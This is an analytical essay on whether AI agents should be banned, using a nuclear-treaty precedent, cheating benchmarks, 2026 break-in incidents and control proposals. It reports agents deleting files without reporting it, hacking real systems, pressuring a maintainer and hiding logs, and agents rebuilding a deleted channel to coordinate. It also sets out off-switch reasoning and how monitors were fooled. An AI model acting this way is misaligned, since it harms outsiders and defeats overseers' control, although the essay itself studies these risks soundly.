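Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions is more of a burden when the work must happen faster than a person can read, or at three in the morning. Meaningful approvals also take longer. In fifteen seconds, a person can stop a command that deletes a customer database, but can't judge whether a change to a program is correct. Quick approvals would therefore take little time but stop only blunders, and careful ones would use up much of the time that people save by using an agent.

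### The same scenarios, very different agents

A regulator could avoid most of these drawbacks by forbidding only the agents that misbehave, if agents differ enough. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the safety-testing company Gray Swan, contains evidence that they do. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the job properly. Gray Swan put 20 models through the same 25 scenarios and recorded how often each one cheated. The scores below come from the tracker and from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

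| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one scenario, agents had to free up space in storage shared by several teams of programmers. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan counts this as cheating because the agent crossed a boundary it should have respected.

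Every system in the table worked as an agent on the same jobs, so being an agent cannot explain why one cheated in fewer than 1 per cent of runs and another in more than 60 per cent. The difference must come from something else, such as how the developer trained the model or how capable it is. The intervals around the scores are wide (from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of the leaders is uncertain, but the gap between the top and the bottom is too large for intervals of that size to explain.

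This is a good argument against treating all agents as equally dangerous, but it does little to show that agency doesn't matter. Oxygen doesn't explain why one house burns and the next doesn't, yet removing it would put the fire out. The agent in the storage scenario could delete the file only because it had permission to. A tool would have suggested the deletion, and a person might have asked whose file it was.

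The models in the table also differ in capability, so the scores do not isolate the effect of training. A model that can do a job honestly has less need to cheat. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the code that evaluates the work. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Some of the scores in Gray Swan's test may therefore be low because the jobs were easy for the best models, and those models may cheat more as people give them harder work.

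Changing an agent's surroundings or instructions can also change how often it cheats, while leaving it an agent. According to *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the surroundings that closed off shortcuts cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative fall of 88 per cent, and the agents completed as many tasks as before. Instructions help too, but less reliably. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Without any warning, the models cheated 33.0 per cent of the time. When the instructions listed the forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and for four models a warning made cheating more common.

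### How much a good score is worth

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents that misbehaved in real use. A language model classed 79 per cent of the incidents as negligible or minor and 3.4 per cent as severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. The reports are unverified, and they can't be used to calculate an accident rate because few people post about jobs that went well. But they suggest that when agents cheat or otherwise misbehave, the usual result is annoyance rather than catastrophe.

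Conversely, an agent with a good score could still do something terrible. Suppose an agent completes 125 runs without cheating. Its true cheating rate could still be 2.4 per cent, because an agent with that rate would do this about one time in twenty. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million runs without cheating. Computers can simulate that many, but the simulations would also have to resemble the rare situation in which the agent would do real damage, and nobody knows what that situation is.

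Agents also behave differently in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone saw a teammate's cheat in a shared record. When the record showed that the cheat had succeeded, 94 per cent of them cheated too, and even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent did. On new problems, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen a cheat succeed cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. An inspector who tested these agents one at a time would have approved many that later cheated in a group.

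A model that does well on one kind of test may do badly on another. Faisal reports that the ranking changes when Gray Swan measures prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an agent reads. Google's newest models are among the hardest to hijack this way, although some of them cheat much more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Newer models also don't always behave better. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that a predecessor of Gray Swan's best performer attempted forbidden attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

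The UK institute had already tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports rates between 7.8 and 14.1 per cent over 475 runs per model. The best laboratories' models differed much less from one another than the models at the top and bottom of Gray Swan's list. The trade publication CyberScoop quotes the institute's finding that models "did not reliably report this behavior when asked". An inspector therefore cannot rely on asking an agent about its behaviour and has to watch what it does.

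Researchers also continue to find other kinds of misconduct when they construct situations to provoke it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports agents sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Tests like these can prove that an agent is unsafe in some situation, but not that it is safe in all of them. A rule that spared harmless agents would need at least a reasonable approximation to that proof of safety.

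### The precedent of the canal

Someone who favours a ban can accept all the evidence of harmless agents and deny that it matters. The NPT forbade even peaceful nuclear explosions, despite their possible use in digging canals. Similarly, evidence that a million agents had behaved well would not refute the case for a ban if another that looked just like them could cause a disaster.

The argument may be stronger for agents than it was for explosives. A government with a peaceful device had to decide to misuse it and, as Brazil pointed out, would have needed several more steps to make a usable weapon. An agent's owner can give it a new goal in a sentence. An agent can also cause harm without any person deciding to cause it, as in the 2026 incidents in which agents broke into real companies' systems during tests. And a company can run thousands of copies of an agent, all with the same hidden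 flaw, while an explosive can go off only once.

This is a serious argument, and it defeats any defence of agents that only lists good ones. But the drafters refused to make an exception for canals because they could not tell harmless devices from dangerous ones and could do without the harmless ones. The precedent supports a ban on agents only where both are true of the agents.

Some harmless agents can be told apart from dangerous ones. Stein observes that the underlying model determines how inclined an agent is to misbehave, but its functions determine whether it can act on that inclination harmfully. Some of those functions can be removed without loss, as an agent that sorts invoices will sort them just as well without the power to make payments. Engineers could not make an excavation charge useless in war by removing a part, because the explosion that moves the earth is also the weapon.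 If an agent can only read files and write a report, an inspector can establish from its permissions that it will not empty a bank account, without knowing anything about its goals. The agent might still mislead whoever reads the report, but a tool that writes reports could do the same.

Engineers never developed a peaceful nuclear explosive that differed from a weapon, although Japan and Italy had allowed for the possibility. But they have already developed many AI agents that differ from dangerous ones. Some have limited abilities, such as a weak model that books meeting rooms, and others have limited access, such as a proof-writing system that can access only a proof checker.

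But an owner can undo such limits. Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming agent, normally asks for permission before risky actions, but Stein notes that a setting skips these requests. A regulator can have some confidence in limits that a cloud company enforces on its own computers, where it keeps records and the customer cannot change the software, but little in the same limits on a private machine. So a regulator can recognise harmless agents mainly when someone other than the user controls them, or when the model is too weak for the limits to matter.

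A regulator has to judge a highly capable model with wide access to the internet, money or other computers by its behaviour, and the tests of behaviour are not good enough. Such an agent closely resembles a peaceful nuclear device. An agent that manages a company's servers has the skills and passwords it would need to wreck them, so the regulator has to trust both the owner's intentions and the agent's conduct. But the comparison is imperfect, because a tester can run the same agent in thousands of simulated emergencies and see what it does, whereas no number of test explosions would have shown an inspector what India meant to do with the next device. Better tests could therefore shrink the group of agents that nobody can classify.

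### What each ban takes away

Peaceful nuclear explosions easily met the second condition, because no state ever officially asked the nuclear powers to provide them, even when they were on offer. By contrast, people are already installing MCP servers in large numbers. Stein counted 78 million downloads in 16 months. Official requests and downloads are different measures, and neither shows monetary value.

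This comparison admittedly uses hindsight. In 1968 several governments thought they were giving up something important, and they were wrong. The promised benefits of agents could also fail to appear. Anthropic sells agents, so its list of their achievements should be read with that interest in mind. But enthusiasts for nuclear canals were predicting a benefit, while a firm whose agents have repaired its software already has one. If agents did disappoint, firms would stop paying for them and a ban would give up little. That would be a reason to wait and see what they are worth, but waiting is risky if the danger is growing faster than the evidence.

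Some agents also reduce the danger that a ban is meant to address. Anthropic's researchers worked on formal verification because AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, so the usual defences are no longer enough. If a government banned agents, law-abiding programmers would lose the fastest way to repair their software, while criminals with a downloaded model could still attack it. Peaceful nuclear explosions, by contrast, never protected anyone from nuclear weapons, so giving them up did not make a state more vulnerable to nuclear attack.

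The NPT reduced the loss by letting the nuclear powers carry out peaceful explosions for other states. A similar arrangement for AI would let a few licensed companies run capable agents for customers, who would receive the finished work but never hold the model. Many customers already buy AI roughly this way. The arrangement would preserve more of the value than an outright ban and let a regulator watch the agents. But governments would have to stop the spread of capable models that anyone can download, and the licensed companies would gain the exclusive access that makes a seizure of power easier. An agent is also useful only if the customer lets it into his own accounts and computers, whereas an excavation charge could stay under its supplier's control until it exploded.

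People would be right to give up a great deal of convenience to avoid a catastrophe such as losing control of AI. But the NPT is not a precedent for a sacrifice of that size, because its members were never asked to make one. The two conditions also tend not to hold for the same agents. Weak, closely confined agents are easy to recognise as harmless, so there is no need to ban them. Nobody can certify that capable, general agents with wide access are harmless, and these agents do the most valuable work. Claude Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many freelance projects as the next models in Anthropic's comparison, and it can do this only because its users let it act.

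## The argument that agency is what makes loss of control possible

People might give up even very useful agents if keeping them carried a real chance of losing control of AI for good. The argument that it does has four steps:

1. Almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to stay running and gain resources.
2. Training can give a system goals that nobody intended.
3. A capable system with such goals and the means to act may therefore resist correction.
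4. A system without goals has no reason to resist.

If all four claims are true, a society that built only AI systems without goals could make them as intelligent as it liked and never have to fight them for control.

### Why different goals lead to the same subgoals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve their own abilities and keep their present goals unchanged, unless their designers took care to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). These aims are instrumental goals, meaning that they help a system achieve its other goals. A system with no fear of death could still protect itself because it has worked out that it can't finish its job if somebody switches it off.

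Suppose an agent will finish its task with probability 0.9 if nobody interferes, but there is a 0.2 probability that its operators will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If disabling the switch takes some effort and costs it 0.05, it still succeeds with probability 0.85. In general, disabling the switch pays whenever

s × p > c

where s is the chance that someone would use the switch, p is the chance of success without interference, and c is the cost of disabling it. The task itself does not appear in the inequality, so the reasoning applies to curing a disease as much as to making paper clips.

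The inequality also shows where the argument is weak. The off switch poses little threat to an agent that expects to finish in ten minutes, so s is tiny. If tampering is difficult, or operators would notice and respond, c is large. Designers could also try to give the agent a goal that includes stopping when told, so that being switched off no longer counts as failure. Bengio and colleagues reply that nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals to rule out unwanted behaviour.

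Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a toy version, switching an agent off leads to one final outcome, while leaving it on lets it reach any of nine others. If each of the ten is equally likely to be the one its goal ranks highest, staying on is the better choice nine times out of ten. But the mathematics describes perfect optimisers whose goals are drawn more or less at random. Developers do not pick goals that way, and training does not produce perfect optimisers.

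Bengio and colleagues overstate the risk when they write that dangerous subgoals are likely to emerge "no matter the initial goal". Their reasoning is convincing for an agent with an open-ended goal and a long time to pursue it, especially if it understands that people may interfere. It is much less convincing when the task is narrow and ends at a set time, such as sorting invoices until five o'clock.

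### Goals that nobody chose

Developers give an agent its goals indirectly, by rewarding behaviour, and the system learns whatever earns the reward. One danger is goal misspecification, in which the reward differs from what the developers want. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to drafting a law without loopholes, which is hard when someone has a strong interest in finding them.

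Goal misgeneralisation is harder to notice, because it can happen even when the reward is correct. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a program on levels of a video game in which the coin it had to reach was always at the far right. When they put the coin elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. It had behaved perfectly in training, so no test on the original levels would have revealed whether it had learned to reach the coin or only to run right.

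A system might also learn to seize control of the mechanism that gives it rewards. Bengio and colleagues cite a result by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne that a system able to do this would maximise its reward by tampering with the mechanism and then protecting itself. People would want to repair the mechanism, so the system would have a reason to stop them.

MINT Lab's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) describes a 2026 experiment on how flawed training affects a modern agent. Qi and colleagues trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 exercises that Anthropic had flagged because a model could cheat on them. By the end it cheated in 40 per cent of its attempts. Anthropic later tested this model in a simplified simulation of a real attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while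 eight of Anthropic's ordinary models never did.

This is good evidence that training can produce dangerous behaviour nobody asked for. But the researchers left out the monitoring and corrective training that Anthropic normally uses, and the company calls the set-up a pessimistic stand-in for real development. The model had also learned a habit of cheating to get a good score, which falls short of having a plan for the future.

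### Three conditions at once

Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can take control from people only if it has intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. It needs intelligence to find a plan that works, affordances to carry it out and a goal that makes the plan worth carrying out. Removing any one of the three should therefore prevent most loss of control.

| What is removed | What is left | How the protection could fail |
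|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | A weak agent that makes mistakes but cannot outwit anyone | Its owner installs a better model |
| Affordances | A capable system with goals, confined to a sealed computer | It finds a way out or persuades someone to help |
| Goal-directedness | A capable forecaster | A user supplies a goal, or training produces one |

Bengio and colleagues use "agency" to mean the combination of intelligence, affordances and goals, and on their account this combination is the hazard. The claim that agency makes loss of control possible is therefore almost true by definition. A ban on "agents" in the everyday sense, meaning models that run in a loop with tools, would forbid many systems that lack the intelligence to threaten anyone. Limiting intelligence or affordances instead could reduce the same danger while leaving agents legal.

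The three do not offer equal protection, however. An intelligent system with goals has a reason to regain any affordances it has lost, and may be clever enough to do so, whereas a system without goals has no reason to acquire them. This is the best argument for restricting goal-directedness in particular. Unfortunately, goals are also the hardest of the three for an inspector to see.

Bengio and colleagues rest their case on the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when a disaster would be extreme and nobody can estimate its probability. They do not claim to know how likely a loss of control is, but they cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superhuman AI above 10 per cent. Those researchers were giving opinions about systems that did not yet exist. By the summer of 2026 there was more direct evidence.

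### Break-ins during the tests of 2026

That summer several companies disclosed that agents under test had entered real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases. In each, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected.

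Claude Mythos 5 did the most damage. It published a harmful package in the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used what it obtained to enter a real security company's database. Along the way, it looked for money to buy a phone number it needed to open an account. Nobody had told it to acquire money. This was a small instrumental goal of the kind Omohundro had described, and it arose from an ordinary exercise.

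The other models went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded users' data and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped when it realised they were real. When Anthropic re-ran this model from earlier points in the run, it usually carried on, so it may have stopped by luck. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other people's systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

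Anthropic first explained the incidents as honest mistakes by models that believed they were in a simulation, but it withdrew that explanation in September. When its researchers edited the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model behaved much as before until the evidence became unambiguous. They concluded that it had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. They found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight.

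The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in July, although it had deliberately enabled internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst of these, it submitted harmful code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that when someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI (2026) states that the incident did no real-world harm.

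AISI's researchers then replayed the incident in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). They added up to 16 clarifications to the model's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers stopped to ask, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. Even after they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

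The institute also built 100 new scenarios to test whether other models would do the same. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in most of its runs the model correctly stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason, so it might have gone further if the attack had been easier.

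The attack on Hugging Face was much larger. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, who found that 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had discovered a way to communicate although the company meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them worked together on the attack so they could cheat on a test. Scientific American reports that when OpenAI deleted the message board they were using, the agents re-created it by another method. Platformer reports that agents also repeatedly tried to alter the records of their actions, but mostly failed. To Cotra, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

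### What the incidents support

The OpenAI agents come closest to resisting correction, because they regained a resource the company had taken away. In the other cases too, agents acquired accounts and access that nobody had given them, because these helped with the job. There is now evidence from outside the laboratory that a goal as ordinary as passing a test can lead capable agents to gather resources and defeat restrictions. Bengio and colleagues had predicted this behavior from agents with innocuous goals.

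There is much less evidence that the agents had goals of their own. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably trying to complete its task, though they admit that its motives are hard to analyse. Anthropic's investigators reached the same view of their four cases. Some of those models tried to stop, which is the opposite of what an agent determined to keep running would do. Cheating on a test is very different from wanting to escape human control for good, and nobody has shown how much closer better models would come to wanting that.

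The circumstances were also unusual, because the testers had asked the models to attack computers and had switched off the safeguards in customers' versions. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but its own follow-up gives some reason to doubt this. In simulated jobs such as software and data engineering, with no hacking involved, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its workspace in about 60 per cent of runs.

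Newer models did better on that test, with Opus 5 trying it in 15 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Bengio and colleagues had cited evidence that models trained with more computing power become more prone to deception, and these results suggest that developers can counteract that tendency. Järviniemi and colleagues are cautious about similar gains in their own scenarios, because the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that they were being tested, and may behave differently when they do not. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2 per cent of runs.

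The incidents support the idea that the combination can be broken in several places. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure was a lack of monitoring. Cutting off internet access and adding monitoring would both leave the system an agent. These remedies have limits, though, since OpenAI's agents found their own way out of containment, and a stronger model would presumably find more ways.

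### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Moody calls talk of agents "going rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and obscures important issues. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, agrees. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. She thinks the word "rogue" obscures the human decisions that made the incidents possible.

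This objection is right that people were responsible, since they chose the exercises, connected the computers and failed to watch. But no one asked Mythos 5 to pressure a stranger, and knowing that the agent was only trying to finish an exercise would not have helped the maintainer. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, emphasises that agents kept choosing routes their operators had not authorised, and that the problem appears at several companies with strong commercial reasons to prevent it. Some of the OpenAI agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, and Moody concedes that he cannot see how to describe this without human vocabulary.

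*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer 2026, written with Nobel Suhendra) objects that the underlying theory assumes a machine intelligent enough to defeat humanity yet unable to see that ruining the world is an absurd way to carry out a request. The essay argues that a truly general intelligence would step back and question the request. It concludes that the incidents show the limits of today's language models' generality, not rebellion, because these models cannot question a request in this way.

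AISI's replays fit this account only in part. Most of the models could say that an attack would harm a real person, and they attacked anyway. They had the relevant understanding in some form, but it did not stop them. Archer could answer that replying to a question is different from questioning one's own plan. That may be true, but a system that cannot question its plan becomes more dangerous as it gets better at carrying plans out. Omohundro's argument also does not depend on a failure of understanding, because a system can understand what people would have preferred and still pursue the goal that its training gave it.

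### Losing control without a rebellion

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to consider what people want, and people lose the ability to object by striking, resigning or refusing to cooperate. Each replacement can be sensible on its own and popular with the managers who make it. Grey and Segerie classify such dangers as systemic and note that they do not require any single AI system to behave badly.

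Agency still matters, because institutions can replace people much faster if AI does the work than if it only advises. A tool-only rule would therefore preserve much of people's bargaining power, but it would protect their jobs better than their judgement. Suppose a benefits official used to decide 20 cases a day and now decides 200, at 2.4 minutes each, with the help of a program that recommends an answer. If rejecting a recommendation means writing a justification that takes 24 minutes, ten rejections take up half the working day. Soon the official accepts nearly everything. The program has no goal and no means of acting, and a person signs every decision, but the program's designers now decide who gets benefits.

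Kulveit and colleagues make an argument about incentives, and there is little evidence to test it against because the process they describe has hardly begun. States that live on oil revenue offer a partial comparison, since a government that does not need its citizens' taxes can more easily ignore them. Voters might also notice a slow decline and reverse it, which they could not do after a sudden takeover. The reply is that voters would be relying on institutions that no longer depended on them.

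Forecasts can also take control out of people's hands by changing what they predict. Suppose a bank has a 2 per cent chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast, and that frightened depositors add 0.9 percentage points to that risk for every point in the published figure. A forecast of 2 per cent raises the real risk to 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 per cent. A forecaster that updates its figure only to keep it accurate will then publish 3.8, which raises the risk to 5.4 per cent, and so on until the figure settles at 20 per cent. At that point the forecast is accurate, and publishing it has made the bank ten times as likely to fail.

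### When a tool acquires goals

The same feedback could turn a forecaster into something like an agent. In a variant of the example, depositors flee if the forecast is above 50 per cent and stay otherwise, and the bank fails with probability 0.99 if they flee and 0.4 if they stay. Forecasts of 99 per cent and 40 per cent are both self-fulfilling, but an almost certain outcome is easier to predict well. If developers reward the system for how accurate its published forecasts turn out to be, training will favour the version that forecasts a collapse. The system would then behave as if it had the goal of making the world more predictable, although nobody gave it that goal.

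Bengio and colleagues want to close this route for Scientist AI by keeping its training objective independent of its interactions with the world. The system learns to explain data it had no part in producing, and nobody rewards it for what happens after it answers. If asked about a world in which it has no influence, it would give the first bank a 2 per cent risk. Once depositors read that answer, the true risk becomes 3.8 per cent, so the answer is slightly too low, but the error does not compound.

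Bengio and colleagues guard against hidden goals by training the system on a problem with a single best solution, which is to estimate how probable an answer is, given some evidence and a set of prior assumptions. Training an agent to earn reward lacks this safeguard because many different agents can earn the same reward, including one that behaves well only while someone is watching. A system that distorted its estimates to serve a hidden goal would be less accurate, and training would correct it. More computing power should bring the system closer to the correct solution, so Bengio and colleagues expect it to become safer as it grows.

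This idea holds exactly only in the limit of unlimited training. Suppose a system gives a badly false probability in one answer per million, saying 1 per cent where the truth is 50. On the standard logarithmic measure of error, that answer scores about 1.6 units worse than the honest one. Averaged over a million questions, the penalty is 0.0000016, which would be too small to notice in the ordinary noise of training. There is no particular reason for such a system to arise if nothing in its training rewards it, but the score alone could not rule it out.

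Bengio and colleagues argue for these safeguards in a research plan and do not report a trial of a finished Scientist AI. One part of the plan, having a trustworthy model check the actions of agents, has been roughly tested with other systems. Anthropic ran its existing monitors, which are ordinary language models and classifiers, on the records of its own incidents. One monitor, designed to stop dangerous actions in a programming product, would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's. Another, which read the agents' reasoning after the event, flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic showed it only the actions, it flagged about half of them.

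A guard that estimates probabilities from evidence, as Scientist AI is meant to, might be harder to persuade. But the claim that a highly intelligent system can be kept free of goals will rest only on a design until someone builds such a guard at full scale and tries to deceive it.

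## Prohibitions that keep agency as one condition among several

A government that doubts whether anyone can build a highly intelligent system without goals could instead forbid only agents that are dangerous in some further way. Aguirre's plan, the most detailed of this kind, singles out agents that are also general and highly intelligent. Some other researchers would forbid software that writes and runs its own code, and others would allow agents with narrow skills or limited access.

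### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre calls the combination he fears most the "triple intersection". He gives a test for each of its three properties, with examples from early 2025:

| Property | A system is strong in it if | Strong | Not strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It can do long tasks or take complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or someone could easily make it do so | Self-driving cars, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
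| Generality | It does many kinds of task, including some that nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars |
| Intelligence | It matches human experts at what it does best or, if it is general, across a broad range of tasks | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, MuZero learned several games without being given their rules, and o3 was OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time.

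The rules tighten as a system becomes strong in more of these properties. A system that is strong in none of them faces no requirements. If it is strong in one, its developer may train it freely but may need a safety case (a documented argument that the risk is acceptable) before release. If it is strong in two, its developer must register the training, and the system must pass independent audits. If it is strong in all three, the government must approve a safety plan before training starts. The developer must also guarantee that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level and build in an off switch that nobody can remove.

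This explains why *Keep the Future Human* finds AlphaGo and auction bots among the least problematic systems. Each lacks at least one of the properties, which limits the damage the others can do. AlphaGo plays Go better than any person, but it can do nothing else and people can easily control it. A bidding bot acts all day without anyone's approval, but it is neither general nor especially clever. It might waste its owner's money, but it could not hack the bank to hide the loss.

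Counting properties captures the idea behind it only crudely. MuZero is strong in two, so a program that plays games would need registration and audits. An expert virology system that only answers questions is strong in just one. Aguirre would probably make an exception for it, but that exception would rest on a judgement about viruses rather than on the count.

Until regulators are ready, Aguirre would rely on the courts. The developer of a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm the system caused, even without being at fault, as the owner of a wild animal does. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, that it is safely controllable, or that it used no more than a tenth of the legal maximum of computing power. Aguirre expects companies facing this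 liability to hold off until they can make these systems trustworthy. Companies would also bear the burden of the vague terms, because they would have to prove that a system lacks one of the properties.

The test for autonomy includes the words "could easily make it do so" because a ten-line loop can turn a chatbot into an agent. A model counts as autonomous if a programmer could write a loop that made it act competently by itself, even if nobody has written one. An inspector can check this before the model goes on sale by writing a loop and running it. The test therefore draws the boundary at the model, which is expensive to train, rather than at the software around it, which anyone can change in an afternoon.

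But this also makes the autonomy condition nearly redundant for the most capable models, because almost any model that is general and highly intelligent will work well in a loop. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that greatly increasing one property tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models that plan badly, or "oracles" that avoid answering questions about what to do. As with Scientist AI, a user could get around this by asking an oracle for forecasts instead of advice.

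### Computing power as a stand-in

The only outright prohibition in Aguirre's plan is a cap on computation. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^27 calculations (counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP) or run one at more than 10^20 FLOP a second, unless countries agreed to raise the caps. Developers would have to report their totals once they reached 10^25 FLOP for training or 10^18 FLOP a second for running a model. He estimates that training leading models in early 2025 took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The reporting threshold for running a model is equivalent to about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the cap is equivalent to about 100,000.

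Unlike autonomy, calculations are easy to count, and only a few companies make the chips. To stop companies from dodging the rule by training a small model on the output of a large one, Aguirre includes the calculations that went into the large model in the small model's total.

The caps track intelligence, generality and autonomy unevenly. Training AlphaFold took about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of what GPT-4 took and a five-millionth of the training cap. Yet Aguirre rates AlphaFold, but not GPT-4, as strong in intelligence. Among general models trained in similar ways, more computing reliably improves performance, so a cap can hold back both generality and intelligence. It doesn't track autonomy, because the loop that lets a model act on its own takes almost no effort to write.

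The speed limit is even harder to translate into abilities. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP a second to produce text as fast as a person thinks, so the limit would allow 10,000 to 100,000 copies to run at once. But o3 would have needed roughly 10^20 FLOP a second to solve abstract puzzles at human speed, so the same limit would allow only about one copy.

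Both caps also weaken over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable models, then after five years a developer could match a 10^27 training run with about 10^25, the level at which the duty to report begins. Running models is also becoming more efficient. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing therefore did about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, and a fixed speed limit would have become weaker by the same factor.

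Aguirre calls computing power a "very imperfect" proxy and would let an international agency lower the caps. The agency would have to lower them regularly just to keep the rule equally strict. Each cut would bring smaller clusters of chips under inspection, eventually including machines that ordinary businesses own.

### A stated probability of failure

*Keep the Future Human* would allow some autonomous systems, even quite powerful ones, if their developers could guarantee meaningful human control. People would have to make the key decisions. Where the system acted alone, the developer would have to state the probability that it would exceed its limits and justify the figure. Engineers already do this for other dangerous machinery when they publish the average time between failures.

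A risk estimate for one agent can mislead because software is easy to copy. Suppose a company shows that an agent has a one-in-a-million chance each year of ignoring an order to stop. If a million copies are running and they fail independently, the chance that at least one ignores an order in a given year is 63 per cent. Copies of the same model are unlikely to fail independently, so a flaw might instead show up in thousands of them on the same day. A regulator would have to limit the risk from all the copies together.

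Finding the figure is harder, because testing for very rare failures takes millions of realistic trials. *Keep the Future Human* presents mathematical proof as more promising. A programmer would write software that people can always shut down, then prove that they can. In early 2025 this was possible only for short programs and simple properties. Claude's recent proofs about software libraries suggest that the range is growing quickly. A developer might soon prove that the loop around a model stops issuing commands when someone presses a button.

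Such a proof would be useful, but it would cover only the program it describes. It could not rule out that the agent had already started a copy on another computer or hired somebody to continue its work. OpenAI's agents, after all, rebuilt the message board that the company had deleted. Human control depends on the agent's surroundings as well as its code, and nobody can fully describe those surroundings to a proof checker.

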